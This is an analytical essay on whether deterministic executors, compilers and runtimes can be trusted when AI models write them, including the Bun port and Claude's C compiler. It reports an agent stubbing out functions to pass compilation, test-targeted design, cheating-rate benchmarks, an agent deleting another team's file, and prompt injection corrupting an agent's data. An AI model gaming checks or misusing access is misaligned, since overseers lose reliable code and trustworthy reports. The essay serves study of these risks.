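# Trust in deterministic execution when AI writes the executor

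## What deterministic execution guarantees and what it assumes

A program executes deterministically if it always does the same thing given the same inputs and starting state. Pocket calculators work this way, as does most of the software that banks use to move money. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generally do not, and the same request sent twice often produces two different answers. This is mostly harmless when a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it, but riskier when the model works as an agent, meaning that its output triggers actions through tools such as a payment service or a database.

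Many developers deal with this by having the model only propose an action or a whole plan. An ordinary program, called the executor, checks the proposal against fixed rules and carries it out only if it passes. (The word "executor" also covers programs that run or translate other code, such as interpreters and compilers.) People can then trust a small piece of predictable code and worry less about the model. But models now write executors too, so it matters exactly what that trust was based on.

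### Proposing and executing

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the version called plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a strong model, turns the user's request into a machine-readable list of steps and names a tool for each. The executor takes the steps one at a time and calls the tools. It can be a smaller model or a plain loop of code that matches each step to a function. Sometimes a verifier (a person, a second model or a rule checker) inspects the plan before anything runs.

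Because the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside material, an instruction hidden in a web page cannot add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. In one example, the plan is to find a company report and email a summary to the chief executive. Every step runs as planned, but the email includes text that an attacker planted in the report.

The code can also check each action individually. In *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, Huk treats an agent's output like a form filled in by an untrusted user. In an example from a trading system Huk built, an agent misreads a decimal separator and orders 15,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether instead of 15.5. The order is worth about $40 million, and the code rejects it because a contract file limits each order to $50,000. Huk wants this check to be ordinary code, not another model asked whether the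 order looks dangerous. Just before an approved order goes out, the code also compares the market with the snapshot the agent worked from and aborts if the price has moved by more than a set amount, 2% in the example.

Companies can buy this design ready-made. Amazon Web Services released one version in March 2026, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. The product's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a gateway outside the agent's code that intercepts each tool request, checks it against stored rules and logs the decision.

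Deterministic execution is attractive partly because it applies the rules the same way every time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines this precisely with a checking function that gives every proposal exactly one of three outcomes (approve, reject or escalate). Only approved proposals can change the system's main data.

There is some evidence that deterministic execution helps. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a deterministic engine run the workflow on a travel-planning benchmark and call a model only for limited sub-tasks. Their system broke 11 constraints, while the best earlier system broke 275 using the same model. It produced a fully acceptable plan 35.56% of the time, compared with 18.00% for the earlier system. That is a large improvement, but nearly two thirds of the plans still failed even though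 the engine ran its code exactly as written.

### Replay and its conditions

Engineers can also replay a failure, even though the model might answer differently if asked again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records every response from the model and the tools, and stores each one under a hash of the request that produced it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and with a good hash function, two different pieces of data practically never share one. During replay, the software looks up the recorded response instead of calling the model. A strict mode exposes code that depends on something outside the log, such as the system clock.

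*Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to investment. A model suggests trading signals, a fixed statistical procedure accepts or rejects them, and anyone with the decision log can recompute the resulting portfolio without running the model again.

All this rests on conditions, which *Repair or Resample?* (2026) spells out:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
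- The system's internal steps are deterministic.
- The log captures every outside event that affected the state, including model responses and scheduling decisions.
- The replay software checks that a recorded result belongs to the request in hand before it returns it.

Even a replay that meets all four is faithful only to its own record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) explicitly states that the replay does not establish whether the outside world is still as it was.

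The third condition is the easiest to get wrong, because inputs can go unnoticed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so its output should never vary. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

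The outputs differed because the server's load varied. The number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The server would have given identical output for an identical full set of requests, but a single user can't control what others send, so the output varies for that user. Modified code that kept the order of addition fixed produced the same answer all 1,000 times, though it ran more slowly. Determinism therefore always holds relative to a list of inputs, which may include some that are easy to overlook, such as other users' requests.

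### The August 2026 study

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, measured how much repeatability a deterministic wrapper, or harness, adds. Agents vary from run to run without one. Dhage cites a measurement by Yagubyan across six models and 19 tasks, in which agents called their tools in a similar order each time (a mean similarity of 0.87) but passed them less consistent arguments (0.69).

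Dhage tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, on two invented tasks. One was to calculate expected credit losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. The models did each task 100 times under each of three conditions. The first had no harness. The second forced the agent through a fixed sequence of four states with one permitted tool in each, validated the outputs and limited retries. The third also made the agent write its plan in a set format, and no tool could run until the plan had passed a check. The main score was the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record.

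| Task and model | No harness | Harness | Harness with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit losses, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Credit losses, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

In the middle column, the harness alone made the agent significantly more repeatable in one case and significantly less repeatable in two. Dhage traced this to the plan, which the agent still wrote in free text. Tools, states and outputs hardly varied across successful runs, but the agent would write "load_document" on one run and "Load Document" on another, and these were scored as different.

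Checking the plan removed the problem, though partly because of how the harness logs plans. Once a plan passes, the harness logs a standardised version instead of the model's own words, so the logged wording no longer varies even if the model's does. Dhage's abstract reports a perfect score in all four cases, but the detailed results show one in only three, because Qwen never called the required tool in two of its credit-loss runs.

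Accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 with and without the basic harness, on tasks that were hard to fail. The full harness used 15–17% fewer tokens than no harness, and it made Qwen 14–25% faster but Gemma 41–47% slower. Both tasks follow a fixed sequence of steps to a known answer, so the results are good evidence that a harness can make simple procedures repeatable, but weak evidence about work where the right steps depend on what the agent finds.

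### Determinism, correctness and integrity

Dhage scored accuracy separately from repeatability because a run can be deterministic and wrong. That distinction should be made more widely, and it needs a third term, because people tend to treat three separate properties as one when they call a system trustworthy.

*Determinism* means that the same program, given the same inputs and state, does the same thing. *Correctness* means that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Programmers or models write source code, which people can read and review. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that the computer executes and that hardly anyone reads. *Integrity* means that the binary that runs matches the source code that somebody reviewed.

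Consistent verdicts are poor evidence of correctness. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two gates, both models rather than fixed code, that decide whether a banking agent may act. It ran each gate three times on 108 constructed situations and compared the verdicts with written rules. The more consistent gate agreed with itself 98.7% of the time but matched the rules only 54.5% of the time, and in 46 situations it gave the same wrong verdict all three times. The other gate agreed with itself 93.1% of the time and matched the rules 82.6% of the time.

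Fixed code can also produce poor results. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) replayed 156 checkpoints of a simulation exactly. In one task, six agents had to get through a doorway. A cautious rule that rejected conflicting moves got 31.25% of them through, while handing out random tickets got 90.28% through.

Determinism is more directly useful for integrity. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same binary bit for bit. Two parties can each build the program and compare hashes. If the hashes agree, they have what OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* calls an "independently-verifiable path from source to binary code", though this doesn't show that the source is any good.

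### A payment limit that always fails

Suppose an executor must refuse every payment above $50,000. It stores amounts in cents as unsigned 32-bit numbers, a common format that holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. An amount one cent above that maximum is stored as zero.

A model proposes a payment of $42,949,673.96, which is 4,294,967,396 cents. The executor stores

4,294,967,396 − 4,294,967,296 = 100 cents,

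compares one dollar with the limit, and approves. If the instruction to the bank carries the original figure, nearly $43 million leaves the account.

The executor is deterministic, so it will approve that payment on every run, and a replay will show the same approval. Its integrity is also intact, because anyone who rebuilds the program from its source will get a binary with the same hash, but that binary will contain the same flaw and the program will still be incorrect.

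Casual testing could easily miss this error. The executor judges every amount below $42,949,672.96 correctly. Above that, it wrongly approves only about one amount in 859, those that leave $50,000 or less after wrapping. Because it is deterministic, it approves the payment every time, whereas an erratic check might sometimes have refused it.

This kind of error is well known. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers to check inputs against both the minimum and the maximum they expect. Its entry on overflow, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-190 Detail*, warns that overflow in a quota or limit can lead to a wrong security decision.

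Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* describes a real case from August 2010. Bitcoin's code for checking transactions did not handle outputs so large that their sum overflowed, and one transaction created 184,467,440,737.09551616 bitcoins. That is 2<sup>64</sup> hundred-millionths of a bitcoin, the currency's smallest unit, and 2<sup>64</sup> is the number of values a 64-bit number can take. Developers published a fix within five hours, but many machines still running the old code followed its rules correctly and kept building on the bad record until the corrected one overtook it.

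A faulty safeguard against overflow allowed the $223 million theft from the exchange Cetus, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. Code can be reliably wrong in many other ways. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell took on about $1.8 million in bad debt after a change co-written by the model Claude Opus 4.6 priced a token worth about $2,200 at just over a dollar, as Protos reported in *DeFi, meet Claude*. The auditor who first blamed the model later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

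### The chain from intention to hardware

The wrapped payment is a fault at one point in a longer chain:

**intention → specification → source code → build tools → binary → hardware**

Each link is supposed to carry over faithfully what the one before it laid down, and each can fail to.

| Link | In the payment example | A mismatch with the link before |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | One bad decision by the model should not cost the company much | – |
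| Specification | Refuse every payment above $50,000 | Twenty payments of $49,000 all comply |
| Source code | Text that compares the amount with the limit | The amount sits in a 32-bit number |
| Build tools | The compiler and its helper programs | The compiler mistranslates a sound comparison |
| Binary | The file on the payment server | Someone installs a different file |
| Hardware | The processor and memory | A fault alters the stored limit |

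A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Many compilers are self-compiling, which means an earlier version of the same compiler compiled them. Reading such a compiler's source is not enough to establish what its binary does, because the binary also depends on the compiler that produced it.

A formal proof can connect some of the links. It is a computer-checked mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the ones tested. An attempt to prove that the payment executor never approves more than $50,000 would fail because of the wrapped amounts. But if the specification limited only the *stored* number of cents, the flawed program would satisfy it and the proof would succeed.

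The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone has checked it. It includes whatever nobody has proved correct or otherwise ruled out as a source of failure. It can be small, but it is never empty. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known correctness proofs in computing, and its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly (in the ARM version), about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the program that checked the proof. The compiler used to be on the list, but on some processors it no longer is, because an automatic tool verifies its output.

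In the propose-then-execute design, the model that proposes payments can stay outside the trusted computing base for the $50,000 limit, because the limit should hold whatever the model proposes. But if a model writes the executor, any mistake it makes goes into the code that the limit depends on. People can use a model this way without thinking of the result as AI-written software. Users of the AWS product can describe a rule in plain English, and the service turns it into policy code, which automated checks then screen for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Qiu and colleagues presented their workflows as the work of human experts, but their framework also has a model that drafts workflow code from a description for the user to refine. If a model writes the compiler, its mistakes can reach every executor that the compiler builds, including those whose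 source code a person wrote and reviewed line by line.

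## Compilers and runtimes already written by AI

In 2026 models wrote a C compiler, the front half of a browser's JavaScript engine, and a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript on servers and developers' machines. All three are executors in the wider sense, because they translate or run other people's code. In each project people checked the new program against a reference implementation, an existing program that they took to be correct. The projects differed a lot in what people compared and in how much the results can show.

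### Anthropic's C compiler

C is the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Carlini wanted to know how far agents could get without a person stepping in. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000.

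Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to the shared code repository, merged its changes, and took the next task. No agent was in charge of the others. Carlini set the goal and parts of the design, but put most of his effort into tests, because agents with flawed tests would solve the wrong problem. The compiler can build a bootable version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

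Test suites suited this way of working, because each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel is one enormous job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got around this by using GCC, a long-established free C compiler, as the reference. A compiler translates C files one at a time, so a kernel can mix files from two compilers:

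1. The test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down where the bug was.

Agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Afterwards they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

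This check establishes only that the kernel still works. If Claude's compiler mistranslates a line that the kernel doesn't run during the test, the kernel passes. The check can't compare machine code instead, because two correct compilers usually produce different machine code from the same source.

Claude's compiler also still depended on GCC. Linux on x86 processors starts up in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kB for the code that runs there. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kB, so it calls GCC for that stage. The agents had only begun on an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Anyone relying on that x86 kernel therefore still had to trust GCC and the Rust compiler that built Claude's compiler.

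Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke code that had worked before. Carlini set up automatic tests to prevent this, but couldn't fully fix several of the compiler's limitations. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### How it did on unfamiliar programs

A compiler that passes 99% of its tests may still fail the harsher test of compiling randomly generated programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, which generates such programs in C. They used it for three years and reported more than 325 bugs. Every human-written compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

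According to results posted on its GitHub page, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar tool, YARPGen. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, discusses these results and considers the compiler more sophisticated than anything a university compiler course would produce, but nowhere near GCC or Clang, another widely used C compiler. The samples are small (the true failure rate on Csmith programs could plausibly be from 8% to 22%), and random programs are odder than the ones people write. Even so, a compiler that silently mistranslates several percent of them is a poor choice for building a payment checker.

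The most likely reason for the gap is that the agents had spent two weeks working towards the test suites rather than these programs. Lattner (2026), who created Clang and the compiler framework LLVM, came to a similar view from reading the code, in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and a milestone because its parts form a coherent design. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and Lattner expects the compiler to generalise poorly beyond those tests.

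Lattner also thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, which it had seen in training, into Rust. If so, GCC was partly a source for the new compiler as well as the standard for judging it, so comparing the two could miss errors they share.

### LibJS in the Ladybird browser

The second project had a narrower aim and a much stricter check. LibJS is the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, an open-source web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes porting the front half of LibJS from C++ to Rust. This part turns JavaScript text into a syntax tree and then into bytecode, the compact instructions that the rest of the engine executes.

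Kling, the project's founder, decided what to port, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex translated the code in response to hundreds of small prompts, and Kling then had different models check the result for mistakes. The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks, and Kling would have needed several months to do it by hand.

From the start, Kling required the Rust version to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the C++ version's. Kling reports that every syntax tree and all the bytecode matched, with no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script.

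This is a much more sensitive check than testing whether a kernel works. An ordinary test looks at a final result, which can be right despite a mistake. Comparing bytecode exposes any difference, including one that no test author thought of. It also makes every web page a test case, because nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. Since the rest of the engine was the same for both versions, identical bytecode should behave identically.

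However, the check only compares the Rust version with the C++ version, so if the C++ version mistranslates some piece of JavaScript, the Rust version has to mistranslate it in the same way to pass. "No regressions" likewise means only that nothing got worse, so tests that failed before may still fail. To produce identical bytecode, the Rust version was also deliberately written to follow the C++ version's patterns, even where a Rust programmer would do things differently.

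Ladybird (2026) turned the Rust version on by default on all platforms in February. It kept one setting that switches back to C++ and another that runs both versions and compares them. Kling plans to simplify the code once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version. After the C++ version is retired, new changes can be compared only with older releases.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun was a much larger job, and a model did far more of it unsupervised. Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler would have rejected many of those mistakes.

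*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 ported all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448, staying as close to the original as they could. One agent wrote each piece, two others were told to find what was wrong with it, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers could see only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner monitored the output and read parts of the Zig and Rust side by side. When there were problems, he changed the agents'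 instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

There were many problems. Agents sharing one copy of the code ran version-control commands that interfered with each other's work. When the task was to get everything to compile, Claude put empty stubs in place of functions that would not compile, an example of a habit discussed in the next section. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the stubs and the long comments had stopped.

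The old version of Bun served as the reference, mostly through its tests. Its developers had written these in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents fixed failures until the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running, reported that nobody had skipped or deleted any, and merged the port on 14 May.

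### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things the port had broken, all since fixed. The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig release. In one comparison, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether a condition holds. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of release builds, so the copies that users got never added the file, while the developers' debug copies worked. In a line-by-line comparison, the translation would have looked correct.

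Another fault arose because the port used 64 as a placeholder for a block size, with a comment that the real value would be added later. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. Hitting it triggered an old off-by-one error that the port had copied from the Zig version. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig builds for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the block.

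After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules, so the move to Rust has reduced but not eliminated the risk of memory errors.

### Bun since its release

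Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. Bun (2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older runtime that Bun aims to replace, though the two are still not fully compatible. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes on 10 October. By the end of October, the hosting company Trigger.dev was offering version 1.4.4 to run its customers' tasks (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*). That was still the latest version when a Japanese developer moved two small tools from 1.3 to 1.4 and found that four things had stopped working (エンジニアノート, 2026, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*). All four needed only small edits, and some may be deliberate changes, since Bun's release notes list breaking changes.

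Porting a program also doesn't change the code it depends on. In October, The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reported a flaw in a widely shared decoder for the Brotli compression format. The flaw affected Bun, Node.js and several Python packages, although the demonstrated attack was on one build of Node.js. Because the flaw was in the shared decoder, rewriting Bun's own code could not have removed it.

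Critics worry more about upkeep. Shortly before the stable release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In the previous month, Bun's bot had made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code) and Sumner had made 790. The release did arrive, but people can't closely review code that changes that fast.

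### A model's agent on a runtime the model wrote

Claude Code, the agent Sumner used for the port, runs on Bun and has used the Rust version since 17 June, two months before the stable release. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed."

Willison (2026), an independent developer, inspected an installed copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files and the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released as stable. This is convincing evidence that Claude Code uses the Rust port of Bun, but it doesn't establish that the binary was built from the published source.

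A Claude model translated the Bun runtime, and Claude models now act through an agent that runs on it. That agent also helps write Bun's next version. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude."

A mistake in Bun can therefore affect how Claude Code reads files, starts commands, and runs the ordinary code that decides whether a command needs the user's permission. That code is the executor in the propose-then-execute design, and it now depends on a model's work. Claude also does many of the checks on Bun, including reviewing the port and writing first drafts of fixes for bugs that fuzzing finds. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of mistake, it could do so at each of these stages.

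The loop is incomplete, however, because the model runs on servers, not inside the user's copy of Bun, so a bug in that copy does not alter the model. The port also covered only the Zig code. About a fifth of Bun was already in C++, and the engine that executes the JavaScript is JavaScriptCore, which Bun shares with Apple's Safari.

The Rust compiler turns Bun's Rust code into a binary, and Claude's contributions to the next version are source code, which people can at least inspect. This differs from a compiler that compiles itself, where a fault can pass from one binary to the next without appearing in any source.

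Months of use on very many machines is good evidence that Bun handles everyday work, but much weaker evidence that it handles rare inputs. It is almost no evidence against a backdoor, which would be designed to do nothing unusual until someone used it.

### What agreement with a reference can show

The three projects chose different things to compare, and different errors could get past each check:

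| Program | What people compared | On what | What could get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's C compiler | Whether a kernel partly built with GCC still worked | The Linux kernel | Mistranslated code that the kernel did not run |
| LibJS | Syntax trees and bytecode, byte for byte | Two test suites and live web pages | Errors in the C++ version, and scripts nobody tried |
| Bun | Results of the existing tests | About 60,000 tests on each platform | Any behaviour without a test |

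*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) shows how often such checks fail in practice. Hassnain surveyed 34 research systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Eleven had published runnable versions of both the original programs and their translations. Hassnain ran the C and the Rust on newly generated inputs and compared all their output.

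All eleven systems had published faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were crashes or wrong results on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. For 81 of those, the published check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the problem.

Checks have missed some simple errors. One system translated a function that computes *n*(2*n* − 1) into one that computes *n*², so for *n* = 3 it returned 9 instead of 15. Its record showed a pass from a model checker, a tool that can examine every input within set limits, but the program never reached the step that compared the results. That comparison would have missed the error anyway, because it covered only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the two formulas agree. Another system translated the Unix command `tail` so that a request for the last three bytes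 of a file printed the last three lines. A third passed tests on a million random inputs, all at least ten characters long, but failed on an empty one.

Hassnain's own tests also missed defects. Hassnain planted bugs in translations that had behaved correctly, and the tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs, depending on the system. The true number of defects is therefore probably well above 160. Only one of the 34 systems had tested its own check this way.

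The study also recommends testing on inputs that the model could not have worked towards. Bun's agents kept fixing failures until the test suite passed, so the same tests both guided the work and evaluated it. Bun's later fuzzing, Kling's browsing and the Csmith tests of Claude's compiler all ran the new code on inputs that nobody had selected for it. The Csmith tests made Claude's compiler look far worse than its 99% had.

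A reference implementation can also be wrong. In one of Hassnain's cases, the Rust code gave the right answer and the C code did not, but the difference still counted as a defect because the C code was the standard. If a company had a model port the payment executor from the previous section to another language and required identical behaviour, the new version would have to approve the payment of $42,949,673.96 to pass.

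### When there is no reference

Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks some people undersell the Bun port when they call it less impressive because the agents had the old version to compare against. He argues that AI can refine very complex software until it works, provided someone can build a system to verify it. Such a system is much harder to build for a new program. As Lattner says of new designs, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." A company writing its first policy checker for AI agents often has this problem.

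One option is to write several implementations of the same specification and compare their outputs. Csmith tests compilers this way by giving several of them the same random program. If the results differ, at least one compiler must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how a version for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips, found more than 50 compiler bugs without raising false alarms. The method misses any bug that all the implementations share, which is a particular worry if one model wrote them all.

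Fuzzing can also look for behaviour that is wrong in any program, such as crashing or writing outside the permitted memory. This kind of fuzzing would not have caught the faulty `tail` command, which ran without these errors but printed the wrong output.

The remaining option is to state what must always hold, such as the payment executor's $50,000 limit, and test that directly. Random amounts could expose that executor's flaw only if the tester included amounts above the point where the stored number wraps. A thousand random amounts from that range would have about a 69% chance of including one that the executor wrongly approves. A proof that the stated property always holds would cover every input, and models have begun to write compilers together with proofs of this kind.

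## How mistakes and planted flaws get into the source code

Almost all the faults described so far were unintentional, such as the assertion that stopped adding files to a list when Claude ported Bun. But a model can also write code that passes a weak check without doing the job. An outsider can tamper with the model's training data or with a package that the model installs. A model could also plant a flaw to serve its own goals. Researchers have measured mistakes fairly well and cheating on checks to some extent, but they have much less evidence about flaws that models plant deliberately.

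### How often models make mistakes

Published defect rates for AI-written code range from about 3% to 45%, largely because researchers count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and one by Schreiber and Tippe that found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found suspicious patterns in only 2.9% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes). Kraishan searched for text that often accompanies a weakness, such as a password written into the program. That search would not have flagged the payment executor from the first section, because a 32-bit number is not suspicious in itself.

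It is more useful to compare agents with people who worked on similar projects over the same period:

| What researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Merged pull requests followed by a revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
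| Commits later reverted (Claude Code only) | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The first two rows come from Kraishan, who counted any revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) that touched the file a pull request had changed most. Some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work.

The third row comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), who used the same public collection of pull requests but a stricter test. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then had a model decide whether each fix corrected the specific change. The model agreed with a human annotator about as well as two annotators agreed with each other. Within the same projects, an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely as a person's to need a fix. With only 74 such cases for agents and 95 for people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4, but this is the best of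 these measures of mistakes.

The last row is from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public code. For each bug that a person fixed, the census identified the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise traces fewer bugs to agents than to people.

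The census leaves out bugs that agents fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people made 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to other people's changes. If the code in the census follows the same pattern, the omission alone would make Claude Code's measured bug rate about a third of people's, even if it introduced bugs just as often as they do.

The agents of 2025 therefore seem to have made about as many mistakes as people, or somewhat more, on the tasks people chose to give them, which may have been easier than average.

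### Flaws copied from nearby code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether insecure code elsewhere in a project leads newer models to write insecure code themselves. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error, removed the code, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure. The researchers then built each result and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error.

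GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35 percentage points. This is strong evidence that agents copy flaws, because the two versions differed only in whether the similar code was secure. The figures don't measure how often models write insecure code in general, because every task came from a place where programmers had already made a mistake.

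The gap was much smaller, about 8 points, when three of the models wrote a self-contained web application alongside other applications they didn't need to read. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws in both settings. Warning them not to carry over existing bugs helped in the C and C++ tasks, but every agent still did worse with insecure code nearby.

If a company's old payment program stores amounts in 32-bit numbers, an agent that writes the replacement could easily do the same.

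### Code that passes the check without doing the job

Suppose four tests require a payment check to approve payments of $10 and $49,999 and refuse payments of $50,001 and $1 million. A program that refuses only those last two amounts would pass all four tests, but it would also approve a payment of $60,000.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes programming tasks in which agents could do this by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. The empty stubs in the Bun port were a milder case, because they passed the compiler's checks but did nothing.

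How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, though the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

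A company choosing a model to write its executor can use the ranking, but the percentages are harder to apply. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, which is close to what an agent would do to get a bad payment check accepted. But it also counts crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That agent misused its access, which a good executor should prevent, but the misuse is weak evidence of whether the same model would write a bad executor.

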